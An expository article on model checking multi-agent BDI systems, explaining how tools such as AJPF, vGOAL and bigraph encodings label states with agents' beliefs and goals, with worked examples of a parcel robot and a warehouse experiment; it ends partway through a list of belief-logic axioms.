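# Atomic propositions and state labelling in the verification of multi-agent systems: which properties of agents' beliefs and goals can be checked

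## States, labels and temporal formulas

Model checking is a technique for verifying computer systems. A program called a model checker takes a description of a system and a requirement in a formal logic, examines every state the system can reach, and reports whether the requirement holds. Clarke and Emerson developed the technique in the early 1980s, as did Queille and Sifakis independently. Engineers have since applied it to circuits, communication protocols and spacecraft. *Principles of Model Checking* (2008), the standard textbook by Baier and Katoen, reports that it exposed five previously unknown errors in control software for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. Testing missed a bug identical to one that model checking had found, and the bug caused a deadlock during a flight experiment 96 million kilometres from Earth. Testing covers only some of a system's possible behaviours, while a model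 checker covers all the behaviours in the model that engineers have supplied.

A multi-agent system consists of several programs or robots, each pursuing goals in a shared environment. Many of the requirements worth checking for such a system concern what an agent believes or wants. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the typical requirement that the agent will eventually believe it has reached the goal location. A model checker treats even a claim about belief as a bare statement that is true in some states and false in others, so somebody has to decide which states make "the agent believes it has arrived" true.

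### Transition systems

The description of the system takes the form of a *transition system*. In Baier and Katoen's definition it has six components:

- S, a set of states;
- Act, a set of action names;
- →, the transition relation, which lists the possible steps from one state to another and the action that goes with each;
- I, the set of initial states;
- AP, a set of atomic propositions;
- L, a labelling function from S to 2^AP.

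An *atomic proposition* is a statement with no internal logical structure that is either true or false in each state, such as "x equals 0" or "there are no customers in the shop". 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP, so L assigns each state s a subset of AP. This subset, L(s), is the *label* of s and contains exactly the atomic propositions that are true in s.

A *run* is a sequence of states that the system can pass through, starting from an initial state. If several steps lead out of a state, the transition system does not specify which one the system takes or how likely each one is.

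Action names matter mainly when processes communicate. A transition system without them is a *Kripke structure*. Peleska and Huang (2022) use this form in *Theory of Reactive Systems* and require every state to have at least one outgoing step, so that all runs are infinite. Where a real system halts, the modeller adds a step from the final state back to itself.

The modeller chooses AP to suit the requirement. Baier and Katoen illustrate this with a vending machine that has four states: waiting for payment, selecting, delivering soda and delivering beer. Two propositions, "paid" and "drink", are enough to check that the machine only delivers a drink after somebody has put in a coin. The soda and beer states then have the same label, {paid, drink}, so a requirement that depends on which drink comes out needs a larger AP.

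### A robot with beliefs and goals

Much of the work on verifying agents concerns *BDI agents*, whose programs contain explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) traces the idea to the philosopher Bratman, who viewed humans as planning agents, and notes that Rao and Georgeff later gave it a precise logic. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, and they may be partial or wrong. Desires, or goals, are the states of the world it aims for, and they may conflict with one another. Intentions are the desires it has adopted to actively pursue, and they must be consistent. The program stores its beliefs in a *belief base* and its goals in a *goal base*. In each pass of its *reasoning cycle*, it takes in percepts, revises its beliefs, generates desires, filters them into intentions and acts on a plan.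 The belief base and goal base can serve directly as the states of a transition system, as in *Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024).

In a small example, a robot r has to deliver one parcel. The proposition d means "the parcel is delivered", Bd means "r believes d" and Gd means "r has the goal d". The set AP is {d, Bd, Gd}, and there are three states, with s0 as the initial state.

| State | Situation | Label | Possible next states |
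|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | r tries to drop the parcel at its destination | {Gd} | s0 (the drop fails), s1 |
| s1 | the parcel is there, but r has not yet perceived this | {d, Gd} | s2 |
| s2 | r has perceived the delivery and no longer has the goal | {d, Bd} | s2 |

Every run r either stays in s0 forever or spends a finite number of steps there, passes through s1 and remains in s2.

Bd and Gd are atomic propositions, even though d appears in their names. The logic does not connect Bd to d, so any connection between the two has to come from how the modeller assigns the labels.

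### Formulas about single runs

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes single runs. Its formulas combine atomic propositions by means of "and", "or", "not", "implies" and a handful of temporal operators. An atomic proposition p holds at a position in a run if p belongs to the label of the state at that position. The operators then work as follows, where φ and ψ are any formulas:

- "next φ" holds if φ holds at the following position;
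- "always φ" holds if φ holds now and at every later position;
- "eventually φ" holds if φ holds now or at some later position;
- "φ until ψ" holds if ψ holds now or at some later position, and φ holds at every position before that one;
- "φ weak until ψ" holds if "φ until ψ" does, or if φ holds forever.

A system satisfies an LTL formula if the formula holds at the start of every run. Peleska and Huang take only "next" and "weak until" as primitives and define the other temporal operators from them: "always φ" is "φ weak until false", "eventually φ" is "not always not φ", and "φ until ψ" is "φ weak until ψ" together with "eventually ψ".

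The formula "always, Bd implies d" requires that r never believe in a delivery that has not happened. It holds here because Bd is true only in s2, where d is also true. The formula is an *invariant*, a condition on individual states that every reachable state must meet. Invariants are the easiest requirements to check. Three atomic propositions give eight possible labels, and this invariant rules out two of them, {Bd} and {Bd, Gd}. The model checker only has to visit the reachable states and confirm that none has either label.

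The converse, "always, d implies Bd", fails because at s1 the parcel has arrived but r does not know it. The model checker then returns a *counterexample*, a run or part of a run that breaks the requirement. Here it is s0 followed by s1. The search algorithm in *Principles of Model Checking* produces it with almost no extra computation. It explores the system depth-first and keeps the states on its current path in a stack, so when it reaches a state with a forbidden label, the stack already contains the path to that state.

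Baier and Katoen distinguish three possible causes of a violated property: the design is faulty, the model misrepresents the design, or the formula misrepresents what people wanted. The robot's failure plausibly has the third cause. Perception takes time, so it is unreasonable to require r to believe in the delivery at the moment it occurs. "Always, d implies eventually Bd" is a more sensible requirement, and it holds because s1 leads only to s2.

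"Eventually Bd" has the same form as the requirement about reaching the goal location. It also fails, because r can follow the loop from s0 to s0 forever. No finite part of that run is enough to show the failure, since after any number of failed drops the next might succeed.

The last LTL requirement, persistence, is that r should not give up its goal before it believes it has achieved it. The formula "Gd weak until Bd" expresses this, and it holds. On the run that stays in s0, Gd is true forever. On every other run, Gd is true throughout s0 and s1, and Bd is true on arrival in s2. With "until" instead, the formula would fail, because "until" also requires Bd to become true eventually. Neither version requires r to give up the goal afterwards, so a robot that believed it had delivered the parcel but kept trying to deliver it would still pass.

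### Formulas about choices

Some requirements concern what remains possible, for example that from every reachable state some run leads to a state where Bd is true. Computation tree logic (CTL) can express this because it puts a path quantifier in front of each temporal operator, either A ("on every path from here") or E ("on at least one path from here"). The requirement becomes "A always E eventually Bd", which textbooks abbreviate to AG EF Bd. It holds for the robot because Bd is true in s2, which can be reached from both s0 and s1.

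No LTL formula expresses this requirement, as the example shows. Deleting the step from s0 to s1 makes every drop fail and leaves only the run that stays in s0. This was already a run of the original system, so any LTL formula that holds on all the original runs still holds. "A always E eventually Bd" does not, because s2 is now unreachable. LTL can also express some properties that CTL cannot, such as Peleska and Huang's example "on every run, φ eventually holds forever".

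The formula "A always E eventually Bd" holds even though r may fail forever, so it does not guarantee that r will succeed.

### Fairness

Whether the run that stays in s0 should count against the robot depends on why the drop fails. If the gripper can jam permanently, the run describes a real danger. If each failure is bad luck, an infinite series of failures appears only because the model has no probabilities, and the engineer will want to exclude it. A *fairness assumption* does this by considering only runs on which a step that is possible infinitely often is eventually taken.

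For the robot, a suitable fairness assumption is that if "Gd and not d" holds infinitely often, then d holds infinitely often. In LTL, "infinitely often" is written "always eventually", so the assumption is itself an LTL formula. Baier and Katoen prove that a formula holds on all fair runs exactly when "the fairness assumption implies the formula" holds on all runs. The assumption excludes one run of the robot, the one that stays in s0, and "eventually Bd" holds on all the others.

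CTL cannot express fairness in this way, so Clarke, Emerson and Sistla (1986), in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, changed the path quantifiers A and E to range over fair runs only. Their main example was a 251-state model of the alternating bit protocol, which sends messages over a channel that may lose or garble them. All three of their requirements were false at first, because on some runs the channel loses the same message each time the sender repeats it. With fairness constraints, all three were true.

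Fairness assumptions warrant some caution because they can supply a large part of the conclusion. In the robot's case, assuming fairness practically amounts to assuming that the parcel arrives. The check additionally shows that r comes to believe it has arrived.

### How the algorithm extends the labels

In the same paper, Clarke and colleagues set out the classic algorithm for CTL. The model checker starts with the atomic propositions in each state's label, then works through longer and longer subformulas of the requirement, adding each to the labels of the states where it is true. By the time it reaches a formula, it has already dealt with all of that formula's parts.

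Peleska and Huang present a version that needs only five operators, since all the others reduce to them. "A always φ", for instance, becomes "not E (true until not φ)", and "A eventually φ" becomes "not E always not φ". There is one rule for each operator:

- "not φ" goes to every state that lacks φ;
- "φ or ψ" goes to every state that has φ or ψ;
- "E next φ" goes to every state with a step to a state that has φ;
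- "E (φ until ψ)" goes to every state that has ψ, and then, working backwards along the steps, to each predecessor that has φ, until there is nothing left to add;
- "E always φ" requires the algorithm to set aside all states without φ, find the loops among the remaining states, label the states on those loops, and work backwards from them through the remaining states.

The reduced form of "A always E eventually Bd" is "not E (true until not E (true until Bd))". The algorithm works through it from the innermost subformula outward.

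| Subformula | States that receive it |
|---|---|
| Bd | s2 |
| E (true until Bd) | s2, then s1, then s0 |
| not E (true until Bd) | none |
| E (true until not E (true until Bd)) | none |
| not E (true until not E (true until Bd)) | s0, s1, s2 |

A system satisfies a CTL formula if all its initial states end up labelled with that formula. Here s0 is labelled with it, so the system satisfies the formula.

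The CTL counterpart of "eventually Bd" is "A eventually Bd", which is equivalent to "not E always not Bd". The algorithm labels s2 with Bd, and s0 and s1 with "not Bd". To find where "E always not Bd" holds, it sets s2 aside and looks for loops among s0 and s1. The only loop is from s0 to itself. The only step out of s1 leads to s2, so "E always not Bd" holds only at s0. "A eventually Bd" therefore holds at s1 and s2 but not at the initial state, s0. To account for fairness, Clarke and colleagues count a loop only if it contains a state from each set that a fair run must visit infinitely often. If fair runs must visit states with d infinitely often, the loop at s0 no longer counts, and "A eventually Bd" holds at all three states.

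The running time grows only in proportion to the length of the formula multiplied by the number of states and steps, but the number of states can be enormous. Twenty robots like r, working independently, have 3^20 combined states, or about 3.5 billion. In 1986 Clarke and colleagues could check systems of several hundred states in a matter of seconds. By 2008, according to *Principles of Model Checking*, model checkers that stored each state separately could handle between 10^8 and 10^9 states, and more efficient representations could handle far more on particular problems. A computer may therefore run out of memory before the check returns either "yes" or "no" with a counterexample.

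The algorithm uses L only once, to copy the atomic propositions into the initial labels. Everything after that depends on those labels and on the steps between states. A real robot's state would include its position, its battery charge and its whole belief base. But the truth of a temporal formula depends only on the labels along the runs, so these details can affect the verdict on a given set of runs only by affecting a label. Suppose that the modeller mistakenly adds Bd to the label of s1. "Always, d implies Bd" now holds, and the model checker returns "yes", even though the robot still has not perceived the delivery in s1 and takes exactly the same steps as before.

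## How labels are computed from an agent's state

In the parcel example, a person decided which states made Bd true. Real agent programs can have tens of thousands of states, so verification tools compute the labels from the data the agents store. Some tools start from the formula and look up only the propositions that occur in it. Others record everything each agent believes in a state, or match patterns against a diagram of the whole state. The method affects what a label can contain and how much work it takes to add a new requirement.

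### Starting from the formula

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) extends Java PathFinder, a model checker for ordinary Java programs, to check BDI programs. It needs no separate model of the agents because it executes their program in every possible way. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* recommends AJPF for agents programmed in the BDI language GWENDOLEN because it checks the same code that the agents will run in operation.

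Dennis, Fisher and Webster, in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, list the atomic propositions that an AJPF formula may contain:

- B_a f: agent a believes f;
- G_a f: agent a has the goal f;
- I_a f: agent a has the intention f;
- A_a f: the last action that changed the environment was f, and a performed it;
- P(f): f holds in the environment, where agents can in principle perceive it.

In each case f is a *ground atom*, a predicate applied to constants, such as reached(destination).

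AJPF uses two Java virtual machines, which are programs that execute Java code. The inner one runs the agents and can go back to an earlier point to try a different continuation. The outer one runs the temporal-logic algorithm, and it is much faster. The agents' beliefs are complex data structures inside the inner machine, where the outer machine cannot conveniently inspect them. It can easily read a single true-or-false field there, however, and the labelling procedure relies on this:

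1. AJPF parses the formula and lists the propositions in it. For "always eventually B_a reached(destination)", the list has one entry.
2. For each entry, AJPF creates a "concrete" and an "abstract" proposition object in the inner machine and a "native" one in the outer machine. The native object holds a reference to the abstract one.
3. Each time the agent interpreter completes a step, the concrete object inspects the agent's data. Here it tests whether the belief set of agent a contains an object for reached(destination). It writes the answer into a true-or-false field of the abstract object.
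4. When Java PathFinder detects that the program has moved to a new state, it gives the state a number, and the native object copies the answer from the abstract one.
5. AJPF stores the numbers, the truth values and the steps between states as a Kripke structure, and runs its LTL algorithm on that.

A state in this structure consists only of a number and one truth value for each proposition in AP, the list from step 1. If agent a believes that its battery is low but that belief is not in AP, the structure does not record it, and AJPF must execute the agents again to check a formula about the battery.

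Dennis and colleagues reduce this repetition by exporting the finished structure to other model checkers, such as SPIN for LTL or PRISM for probabilities. An engineer can then check several formulas on one structure if AJPF tracked all the propositions in those formulas while building it. Tracking more propositions takes longer, and in their experiments the number of propositions affected the running time more than the complexity of the temporal formula did.

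### Starting from the agents' beliefs

In the language vGOAL, which Yang and Holvoet derived from the older language GOAL, the labels do not depend on the formula. Each agent has a belief base and an ordered list of goals, and all the agents share a *knowledge base* of general rules. The label contains each agent's explicit beliefs and everything that follows from them by the rules. This set is the *minimal model* of the belief base and the knowledge base, the smallest set of ground atoms that includes the beliefs and satisfies the rules.

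In *Making Model Checking Feasible for GOAL*, Yang and Holvoet work out a minimal model for a table with seven blocks. The belief base has seven atoms, each giving the position of one block. Three of them are on(1,2), on(2,3) and on(3,0), where 0 is the table. One rule makes any block on the table a tower, and another makes a taller tower out of a tower and the block on top of it. So on(3,0) gives tower([3]), adding on(2,3) gives tower([2,3]), and adding on(1,2) gives tower([1,2,3]). A further rule makes a block clear if nothing is on it, which gives clear(1). Once no rule yields anything new, there are 25 beliefs, including the original seven.

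The rule for clear blocks depends on the absence of a belief. Such rules can cause problems if an atom depends on its own absence, so vGOAL forbids this circularity. It also requires every variable to range over a finite set, which keeps the minimal model finite.

Yang and Holvoet's algorithm for vGOAL builds the states and their labels together. Starting from the initial state, it repeats the following steps until no new states appear:

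1. Take an unprocessed state and give it an empty label.
2. For each agent, compute the minimal model. Add it to the label under the agent's name, and add its atoms to AP.
3. Use the decision procedure of the vGOAL interpreter to find out what the agent could do next, and what it would then believe and have as its goal.
4. Combine the possible results for the individual agents into new states of the whole system.

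Their small example has two agents, A1 and A2. If the knowledge base is empty, the algorithm treats the initial state as follows.

| | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief base | b1, b2, b3 | b1, b2, b3 |
| List of goals | g1, then g1 again, then g2 | none |
| Stored in the state | {b1, b2, b3} and {g1} | {b1, b2, b3} and ∅ |
| Stored in the label | {b1, b2, b3} | {b1, b2, b3} |

The state includes only the first goal on A1's list, and the label includes no goals. If the knowledge base had the rule "b1 and b2 imply c", both agents' entries in the label would also contain c.

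The published algorithm is inconsistent about whose beliefs these are. It stores b1 in the label separately for each agent, but adds it to AP only once, without the agent's name. By definition, a label is a subset of AP, so "A1 believes b1" and "A2 believes b1" must be different propositions. Otherwise a formula could not distinguish a state in which one robot believes it is at the loading bay from a state in which another robot does.

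### Whether goals enter vGOAL's labels

Yang and Holvoet's earlier algorithm, for GOAL programs with one agent and one goal, includes goals in the labels. Each label is a pair of sets, the agent's current beliefs and its desired beliefs, and the second set is empty once the agent has reached its goal. Labels in the 2024 vGOAL algorithm contain only the current beliefs.

Two 2025 papers by Yang and Holvoet do not settle whether labels can include goals. *Bridging the Semantic Gap in vGOAL for Verifiable Autonomous Decision-Making* turns each goal g into an atom called a-goal-g, a natural candidate for a label. However, it puts these atoms in the states, and its algorithm outputs the states, steps, initial state and final states without a set of atomic propositions AP or a labelling function L. *Efficient Model Checking with Semantically-Equivalent Models for vGOAL* describes labels as representing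 properties "based on state attributes". Goals are among those attributes, so labels could include them, but the paper's wording does not make clear whether they do.

Goals still affect the verdict, because a state is *final* if no agent has a goal left. The 2025 framework attaches the program's termination condition to the states before passing them to NuSMV, an existing model checker for CTL, so a formula can contain the proposition "all agents have finished". A formula can also require an agent to achieve g1 eventually, since a goal in vGOAL is a desired belief and g1 will appear in the label once the agent believes it. But the parcel robot's persistence requirement, "Gd weak until Bd", needs a proposition that is true while the agent still has its goal, and the published 2024 algorithm does not provide one.

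The 2024 pseudocode also mishandles the labelling of final states. Its test for final states loops over a set that the previous line has just emptied, presumably a misprint for the set of current states. Even with that corrected, the algorithm sets final states aside before the labelling step, so they get no labels. The software may well handle this properly, but anyone who reimplements the algorithm from the paper will have to add the missing labels.

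### Matching patterns against the state

A *bigraph* represents a system as a collection of entities, some nested inside others and some connected by links. *Modelling and Verifying BDI Agents with Bigraphs* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2022) translates each agent from the BDI language CAN into a bigraph with four regions, for beliefs, desires, intentions and plans. Each rewriting rule describes a change in the agent by replacing a particular fragment of the bigraph with another. Each state of the transition system is a whole bigraph.

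An atomic proposition is a pattern, a fragment of a diagram that may have gaps where anything can go. The program BigraphER generates the reachable diagrams and checks each one for every pattern. If a diagram contains the pattern, the label of the state it represents includes the proposition.

This gives access to parts of the agent's state that a list of beliefs leaves out. An intention in CAN is a plan that the agent has partly carried out. Completed parts disappear from the diagram, so an intention with nothing left inside it has succeeded. An intention that contains a special failure marker has failed. If the region for intentions is empty, the agent has removed all of them.

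Archibald and colleagues use these patterns to check a drone that analyses dust and takes photographs at the same time. They require that on every run the drone's intention eventually succeeds and the agent removes that intention in the next state. The requirement fails because both tasks need storage. If the drone saves its photographs before it has sent back the dust results, the dust task cannot finish.

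They also tried a version in which the two tasks are separate intentions, but patterns were not enough for it. CAN gives intentions no names, so when one of two intentions disappears, the state does not record which one it was, and no pattern can recover it. Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021), in *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, solve this by extending the language. They give each external event an identifier and one of four statuses: pending, active, success or failure. A pattern can then match states in which the event with identifier 1 has succeeded. On a 44-state model of a delivery drone, they verified that an intention which runs to completion always leads to the status "success" for its event, and that a blocked one leads to "failure".

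Writing patterns takes some expertise. *CAN-verify*, by Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues, presents a tool of the same name that generates them from the requirements. A user can write "In all possible executions, eventually the belief at_venue holds", and the tool produces both a pattern for the belief and the CTL formula "A eventually at_venue". The input has to follow the expected wording exactly. By default, the tool also uses built-in patterns to check whether the agent's task succeeds or fails on some run or on every run.

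### When the labels are read

Agents change their beliefs in several small operations, so the verification result can depend on when a tool reads those beliefs. In AJPF, the person who writes the interpreter for an agent language chooses when this happens. According to Dennis and colleagues, the interpreter usually updates the proposition objects either after applying each rule of the language's operational semantics, which defines how programs run, or after each complete reasoning cycle.

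Suppose the parcel robot r has an unreliable sensor. Within a single reasoning cycle, the sensor wrongly reports a delivery, r adds the belief that d, a second sensor contradicts the first, and r deletes the belief. If the tool reads the labels after every rule, one state has Bd without d, and the invariant "always, Bd implies d" fails. If it reads them only after every cycle, Bd never appears and the invariant holds. Reading them less often is harmless if r acts only at the end of a cycle, but if r can open its gripper mid-cycle, it may do so because of a false belief that the check missed.

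However, reading the labels more often can make a formula fail even when the agent behaves correctly. Suppose r perceives the delivery, and one rule removes its goal before the next rule adds the belief. Between the two rules, neither Gd nor Bd is true, so "Gd weak until Bd" fails, even though r dropped the goal because it perceived the delivery. If the tool reads the labels only after the full cycle, the formula holds.

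AJPF can miss further changes because its two machines do not update together. The abstract objects change after every interpreter step, but the native objects copy them only when Java PathFinder detects a transition, typically where more than one agent could act next or where the program makes a random choice. If a belief appears and disappears between two of these updates, it never appears in the Kripke structure. Dennis and colleagues left the operator "next" out of AJPF's formulas, partly because it is not always clear what the next step of a BDI program is.

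In Archibald and colleagues' bigraph encoding, one step of the agent often takes several rewriting steps, for instance to check whether a plan's conditions follow from the beliefs. The transition system can therefore contain intermediate states, in which the agent is partway through a step. "Next" then refers to the next bigraph, which may be an intermediate state rather than the agent's state after a full step, so some formulas need rewording. Extra states affect "eventually" less, but an "eventually" formula can still be true only because its pattern matches an intermediate state.

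### Different states with the same label

Two states can have the same label and still lead to different futures. In one example from Dennis and colleagues, an unmanned aircraft has to avoid collisions. They track two propositions, "a collision is coming" and "the last action was to evade". In states 4 and 5, the first is true and the second is false. State 5 leads only to state 6, where the aircraft has evaded, but state 4 leads only to state 5, where it has not yet evaded.

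If AJPF identified states by their labels, it would merge states 4 and 5 into one state with a step to itself and a step to 6. In the merged model, the aircraft could follow the loop forever, so "eventually the last action was to evade" would fail from that state, although it holds in the real structure. AJPF keeps the two states separate by giving them different numbers, since they differ in Java data that the label omits.

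In vGOAL, two states can also have the same label when the agent's goals differ. For example, if A1 has the beliefs b1, b2 and b3 in both states, but its current goal is g1 in one and g2 in the other, the labels match even though the agent may drive to different places. The single-agent algorithm for GOAL avoids this problem because the agent has only one goal, which stays fixed until the agent achieves it. Yang and Holvoet treat that algorithm's states and labels as corresponding one to one, which is right as long as no two belief bases have the same consequences under the rules.

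A vGOAL state can stand for several situations, since it contains only the first goal on each agent's list. A1 starts with the list g1, g1, g2. If it completes the first delivery and returns to its original position with its original beliefs, its list is now g1, g2, but the state is the same as before. The algorithm keeps the steps possible in either situation, so after the next delivery the transition system allows A1 to continue with g1 or g2. In one run, A1 therefore pursues g1 a third time, which never happens in the program.

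An invariant that holds in every state of the larger system also holds in every state that the program can reach, despite extra runs of this kind. But "eventually A1 achieves g2" might fail only because of a run that the program cannot produce, and a formula that requires some run to succeed might be true only because of such a run.

Designers can also merge states by leaving information out. Archibald and colleagues chose not to store a log of past actions in the diagram, because the log never influences what a CAN agent does next. With a log, two otherwise identical situations would count as different states if the agent had reached them by different actions, which would make the transition system larger. Without one, patterns cannot refer to an action the agent performed earlier unless the action left some other trace.

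### The warehouse experiment

Yang and Holvoet tested their 2024 method on an autonomous warehouse system with three mobile robots, which carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to one drop-off station. A fourth agent allocates locations so that the robots do not collide. Each robot can move, pick, drop and charge, and each action can fail. Each robot starts with beliefs about things such as its position and battery level. The two possible goals are g1, a delivery from the first pick-up station, and g2, a delivery from the second.

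The software generates the transition system and writes it out as input for NuSMV, which then checks the formulas. The experiments ran on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The table gives five of the ten published scenarios, with times in seconds.

| Goals of robots 1, 2 and 3 | States | Generating the input | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1; g1; g1 | 1,799 | 90 | 1.7 |
| g1; g2; g1 | 3,338 | 213 | 4.8 |
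| g1, g1; g2, g2; g1, g1 | 16,139 | 3,321 | 95 |
| g1, g1, g1; g2, g2, g2; g1, g1, g1 | 22,652 | 6,408 | 220 |
| g1, g2, g1; g2, g1, g1; g1, g2, g1 | 45,743 | 25,023 | 1,461 |

Yang and Holvoet attribute the rise from 1,799 to 45,743 states to going from one goal per robot to three, but each robot in the last scenario also has a mixture of goals. Comparing the second and fourth rows isolates the number of goals better, because each robot's goals in those rows are all of the same kind. The number of states rises about sevenfold between those rows, and mixing the goals then roughly doubles it.

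Generating the model checker's input takes far longer than checking it. In the largest scenario, generation takes nearly seven hours and checking about 24 minutes, so a faster model checker would have saved little time. From the first row to the last, the number of states grows 25-fold and the generation time 277-fold.

In 2025 Yang and Holvoet improved the generation step by storing transitions already computed. They report that this makes the time proportional to the number of states, rather than to the number of states multiplied by the number of goals. Across 30 scenarios, they also found that the number of states eventually stops growing as the robots receive more goals. This is expected from the definition of a state, since there are finitely many possible sets of beliefs and finitely many possible first goals.

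The 2024 paper also offers a quicker way to find errors, which is to check each robot alone with its different goals, and then all three robots together with every combination of single goals. For the largest scenario, these eleven smaller checks covered about 24,000 states in total and took around 25 minutes instead of more than seven hours. Any error they reveal is an error in the full program. Passing all eleven does not show that the full program is free of errors, and Yang and Holvoet do not claim that it does. A fault that arises only when one robot is on its second delivery and another is on its first could go undetected.

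The formulas in the experiment concern safety and completion. The safety formula requires, among other things, that a robot's battery is always at a safe level, and the program counts the level as safe if the robot believes battery(1) or battery(2). The completion formula is meant to require that some run reaches a final state without errors, but the CTL version, "E always (no error implies E eventually finished)", is weaker. It is true of a system whose only run starts without an error, then has an error, and then finishes, because a final state is reachable from the start and the implication holds trivially in the error state. The probabilistic version excludes this case, so the two versions are not equivalent, although the paper treats them as equivalent.

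### Whether the model matches the running program

All of these methods except AJPF's check something other than the running program, so relying on them requires showing that the two correspond. Archibald and colleagues prove that for every step of a CAN agent, some finite sequence of rewriting steps takes the diagram of the old state to the diagram of the new one. The encoding therefore includes everything the agent can do. The theorem as stated does not rule out that the encoding also allows behaviour the agent cannot produce.

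The theorem also concerns the definition of CAN, not any particular interpreter. Xu and colleagues point out that this can matter, because the definition of a BDI language usually allows an agent to choose any plan that applies to its situation, whereas the GWENDOLEN implementation always takes the first one. A check on the definition therefore covers every choice the language permits, not just those the implementation will make.

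For vGOAL, Yang and Holvoet prove the stronger result that the generated transition system and the program's operational semantics are *bisimilar*, which means that their states can be paired so that labels agree and each step of one is matched by a step of the other. In the proof, both systems start in the same state. The algorithm then either calls the interpreter's own decision procedure or reuses an earlier result and moves the goal list forward, and either way reaches the same next state. The theorem describes the program's states in the same reduced form as the algorithm, with only each agent's first goal, so it does not rule out the extra runs that this reduction can create.

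In 2025 Yang and Holvoet identified a different gap, between the verified model and the interpreter that controls the robots. Both use the same code to update an individual agent, but they combine the agents into the system's next state differently. The model waits until every agent has completed its current action, whereas the interpreter proceeds to the next state as soon as one agent has done so.

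In their example, two robots are travelling to Location 5, Robot 1 via Location 2 and Robot 2 via Location 4. The first to request access to Location 5 gets it, and Robot 1 has priority if both request it at once. In the model, both robots finish the first part of their journey before either can request access, so Robot 1 always goes first if both moves succeed. Under the interpreter, Robot 2 could reach Location 4 early, request access before Robot 1 and go first. A model checker would therefore confirm that Robot 2 never enters Location 5 before Robot 1 when both moves succeed, although the real Robot 2 could. This verdict would be wrong even if every label in the model were correct, because the model leaves out a possible run.

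Yang and Holvoet removed the mismatch by changing the interpreter, because changing the model to follow the interpreter would, they say, have made the number of states grow exponentially. The interpreter now waits for all the agents to complete their actions before it makes the next decision. This makes the robots slower, since one with a short task has to wait for one with a long journey. A robot that never reports an outcome would presumably hold up all the others.

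To reduce the waiting, they divided long journeys into short moves of roughly equal duration. In a warehouse with three robots, this cut the time spent on moves from 26 units to 17, but the number of states rose from 1,186 to 2,635 and model checking time from 41 seconds to 219. Both move times were measured with the new interpreter, which makes the robots wait for each other. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of shorter moves, but not how much the robots slowed down when the new interpreter replaced the old one, which did not match the model.

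## What a belief proposition says

The result of checking a property about beliefs depends on what makes "a believes f" true, even if the model matches the running program and the tool reads the labels at the right moments. Agent languages define belief differently, so two agents that store the same information can get different labels.

### Three definitions

AgentSpeak, a BDI language designed by Rao, has the narrowest definition of belief. An agent believes an atom if and only if the atom is in its belief base. In *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues translate a finite version of AgentSpeak into input for the model checkers SPIN and Java PathFinder. The model checker evaluates a belief proposition by looking for the atom in the belief base, without further reasoning.

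AJPF has no single definition of belief because it supports many agent programming languages. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) defines B_a f as true if and only if f follows from agent a's current state by the consequence relation that the language's interpreter implements. Like Prolog, the default relation starts from the stored atoms and applies rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this atom". Language designers can replace it with their own.

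GOAL uses classical entailment, so an agent believes a formula if and only if the formula is true under every assignment of truth values that makes the whole belief base true. The formula can be compound, such as "p or q".

If an agent's belief base contains p and the rule "p implies q", the agent believes p under all three definitions. In GOAL it also believes q, because q is true under every assignment that makes both p and the rule true. It also believes q under AJPF's default relation, where q follows from applying the rule once. In AgentSpeak it does not believe q, because q is not in the belief base.

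The AgentSpeak agent could not actually store the rule, since Bordini and colleagues allow only atoms in the belief base. A programmer would instead write a plan that adds q when p arrives. The agent then believes p for a while before it believes q, so the formula "always, Bp implies Bq" fails for this agent. It holds for the other two as long as they keep the rule.

GOAL and AJPF's default relation also differ from each other. If the belief base contains "p implies q" and "not q", GOAL's classical entailment yields "not p". AJPF's default relation does not, because a Prolog-style rule yields only its conclusion. vGOAL is closer to Prolog than to GOAL in this respect, because its minimal models contain only the atoms that the rules produce.

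AJPF can check systems whose agents are programmed in different languages. In such a system, the formula "B_a q and B_b q" may apply one definition of belief to agent a and another to agent b, and the formula does not show the difference.

### Negation and "or"

An agent can lack the belief that p without believing "not p", because it may have no opinion about p. In GOAL, an agent believes neither r nor "not r" if nothing in its belief base bears on r.

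AgentSpeak makes the *closed-world assumption*, under which an agent believes "not p" whenever p is absent from its belief base. In state s1, the parcel has arrived but the parcel robot r has not yet perceived it, so Bd is false and r wrongly believes that the parcel is undelivered. Under this assumption, the requirement that r never wrongly believe "not d" becomes "always, not Bd implies not d". This is logically equivalent to "always, d implies Bd", which fails at s1.

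AJPF allows only atoms after B, so a formula can contain "not B_a f" but not the stronger "B_a (not f)". An engineer who needs to check that an agent believes f is false has to give the agent a separate atom for the opposite of f, such as undelivered(parcel), and make sure the program adds and removes it at the right times.

A program can also turn missing information into a belief. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that searches a grid of squares for a person buried by an earthquake. If the robot does not believe that there is a human in its current square, it adds the belief that the square is empty and moves on. Once it believes that every square is empty, it can leave. This is sensible if the camera works, but a robot with a broken camera would visit every square, record each one as empty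 and leave the person behind.

"Or" raises a similar problem. Suppose a colleague tells a robot that the parcel is at dock A or dock B. If the robot is a GOAL agent, it can store this statement as it stands, and then it believes "at A or at B" without believing either half. The formula "B(at A) or B(at B)" is false, because it requires the robot to believe at least one of the halves.

In some agent languages, an agent cannot believe "p or q" without believing one of the two. Alechina, Dastani and colleagues study one such language in *Using Theorem Proving to Verify Properties of Agent Programs*. It is SimpleAPL, a small language whose belief bases contain only atoms. They translate the query "p or q" as "Bp or Bq" and the query "not p" as "not Bp". This translation is accurate for SimpleAPL but would be wrong for GOAL, where an agent can believe "p or q" without believing either one.

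### Belief as truth in all possible worlds

Logicians usually define belief without mentioning a belief base. An agent believes φ if φ is true in every world that the agent considers possible. The standard logic for this is KD45, named after its four characteristic axioms:

- K: if the agent believes φ and believes "φ implies ψ", it believes ψ;
- D: the agent never believes both φ and "not φ";
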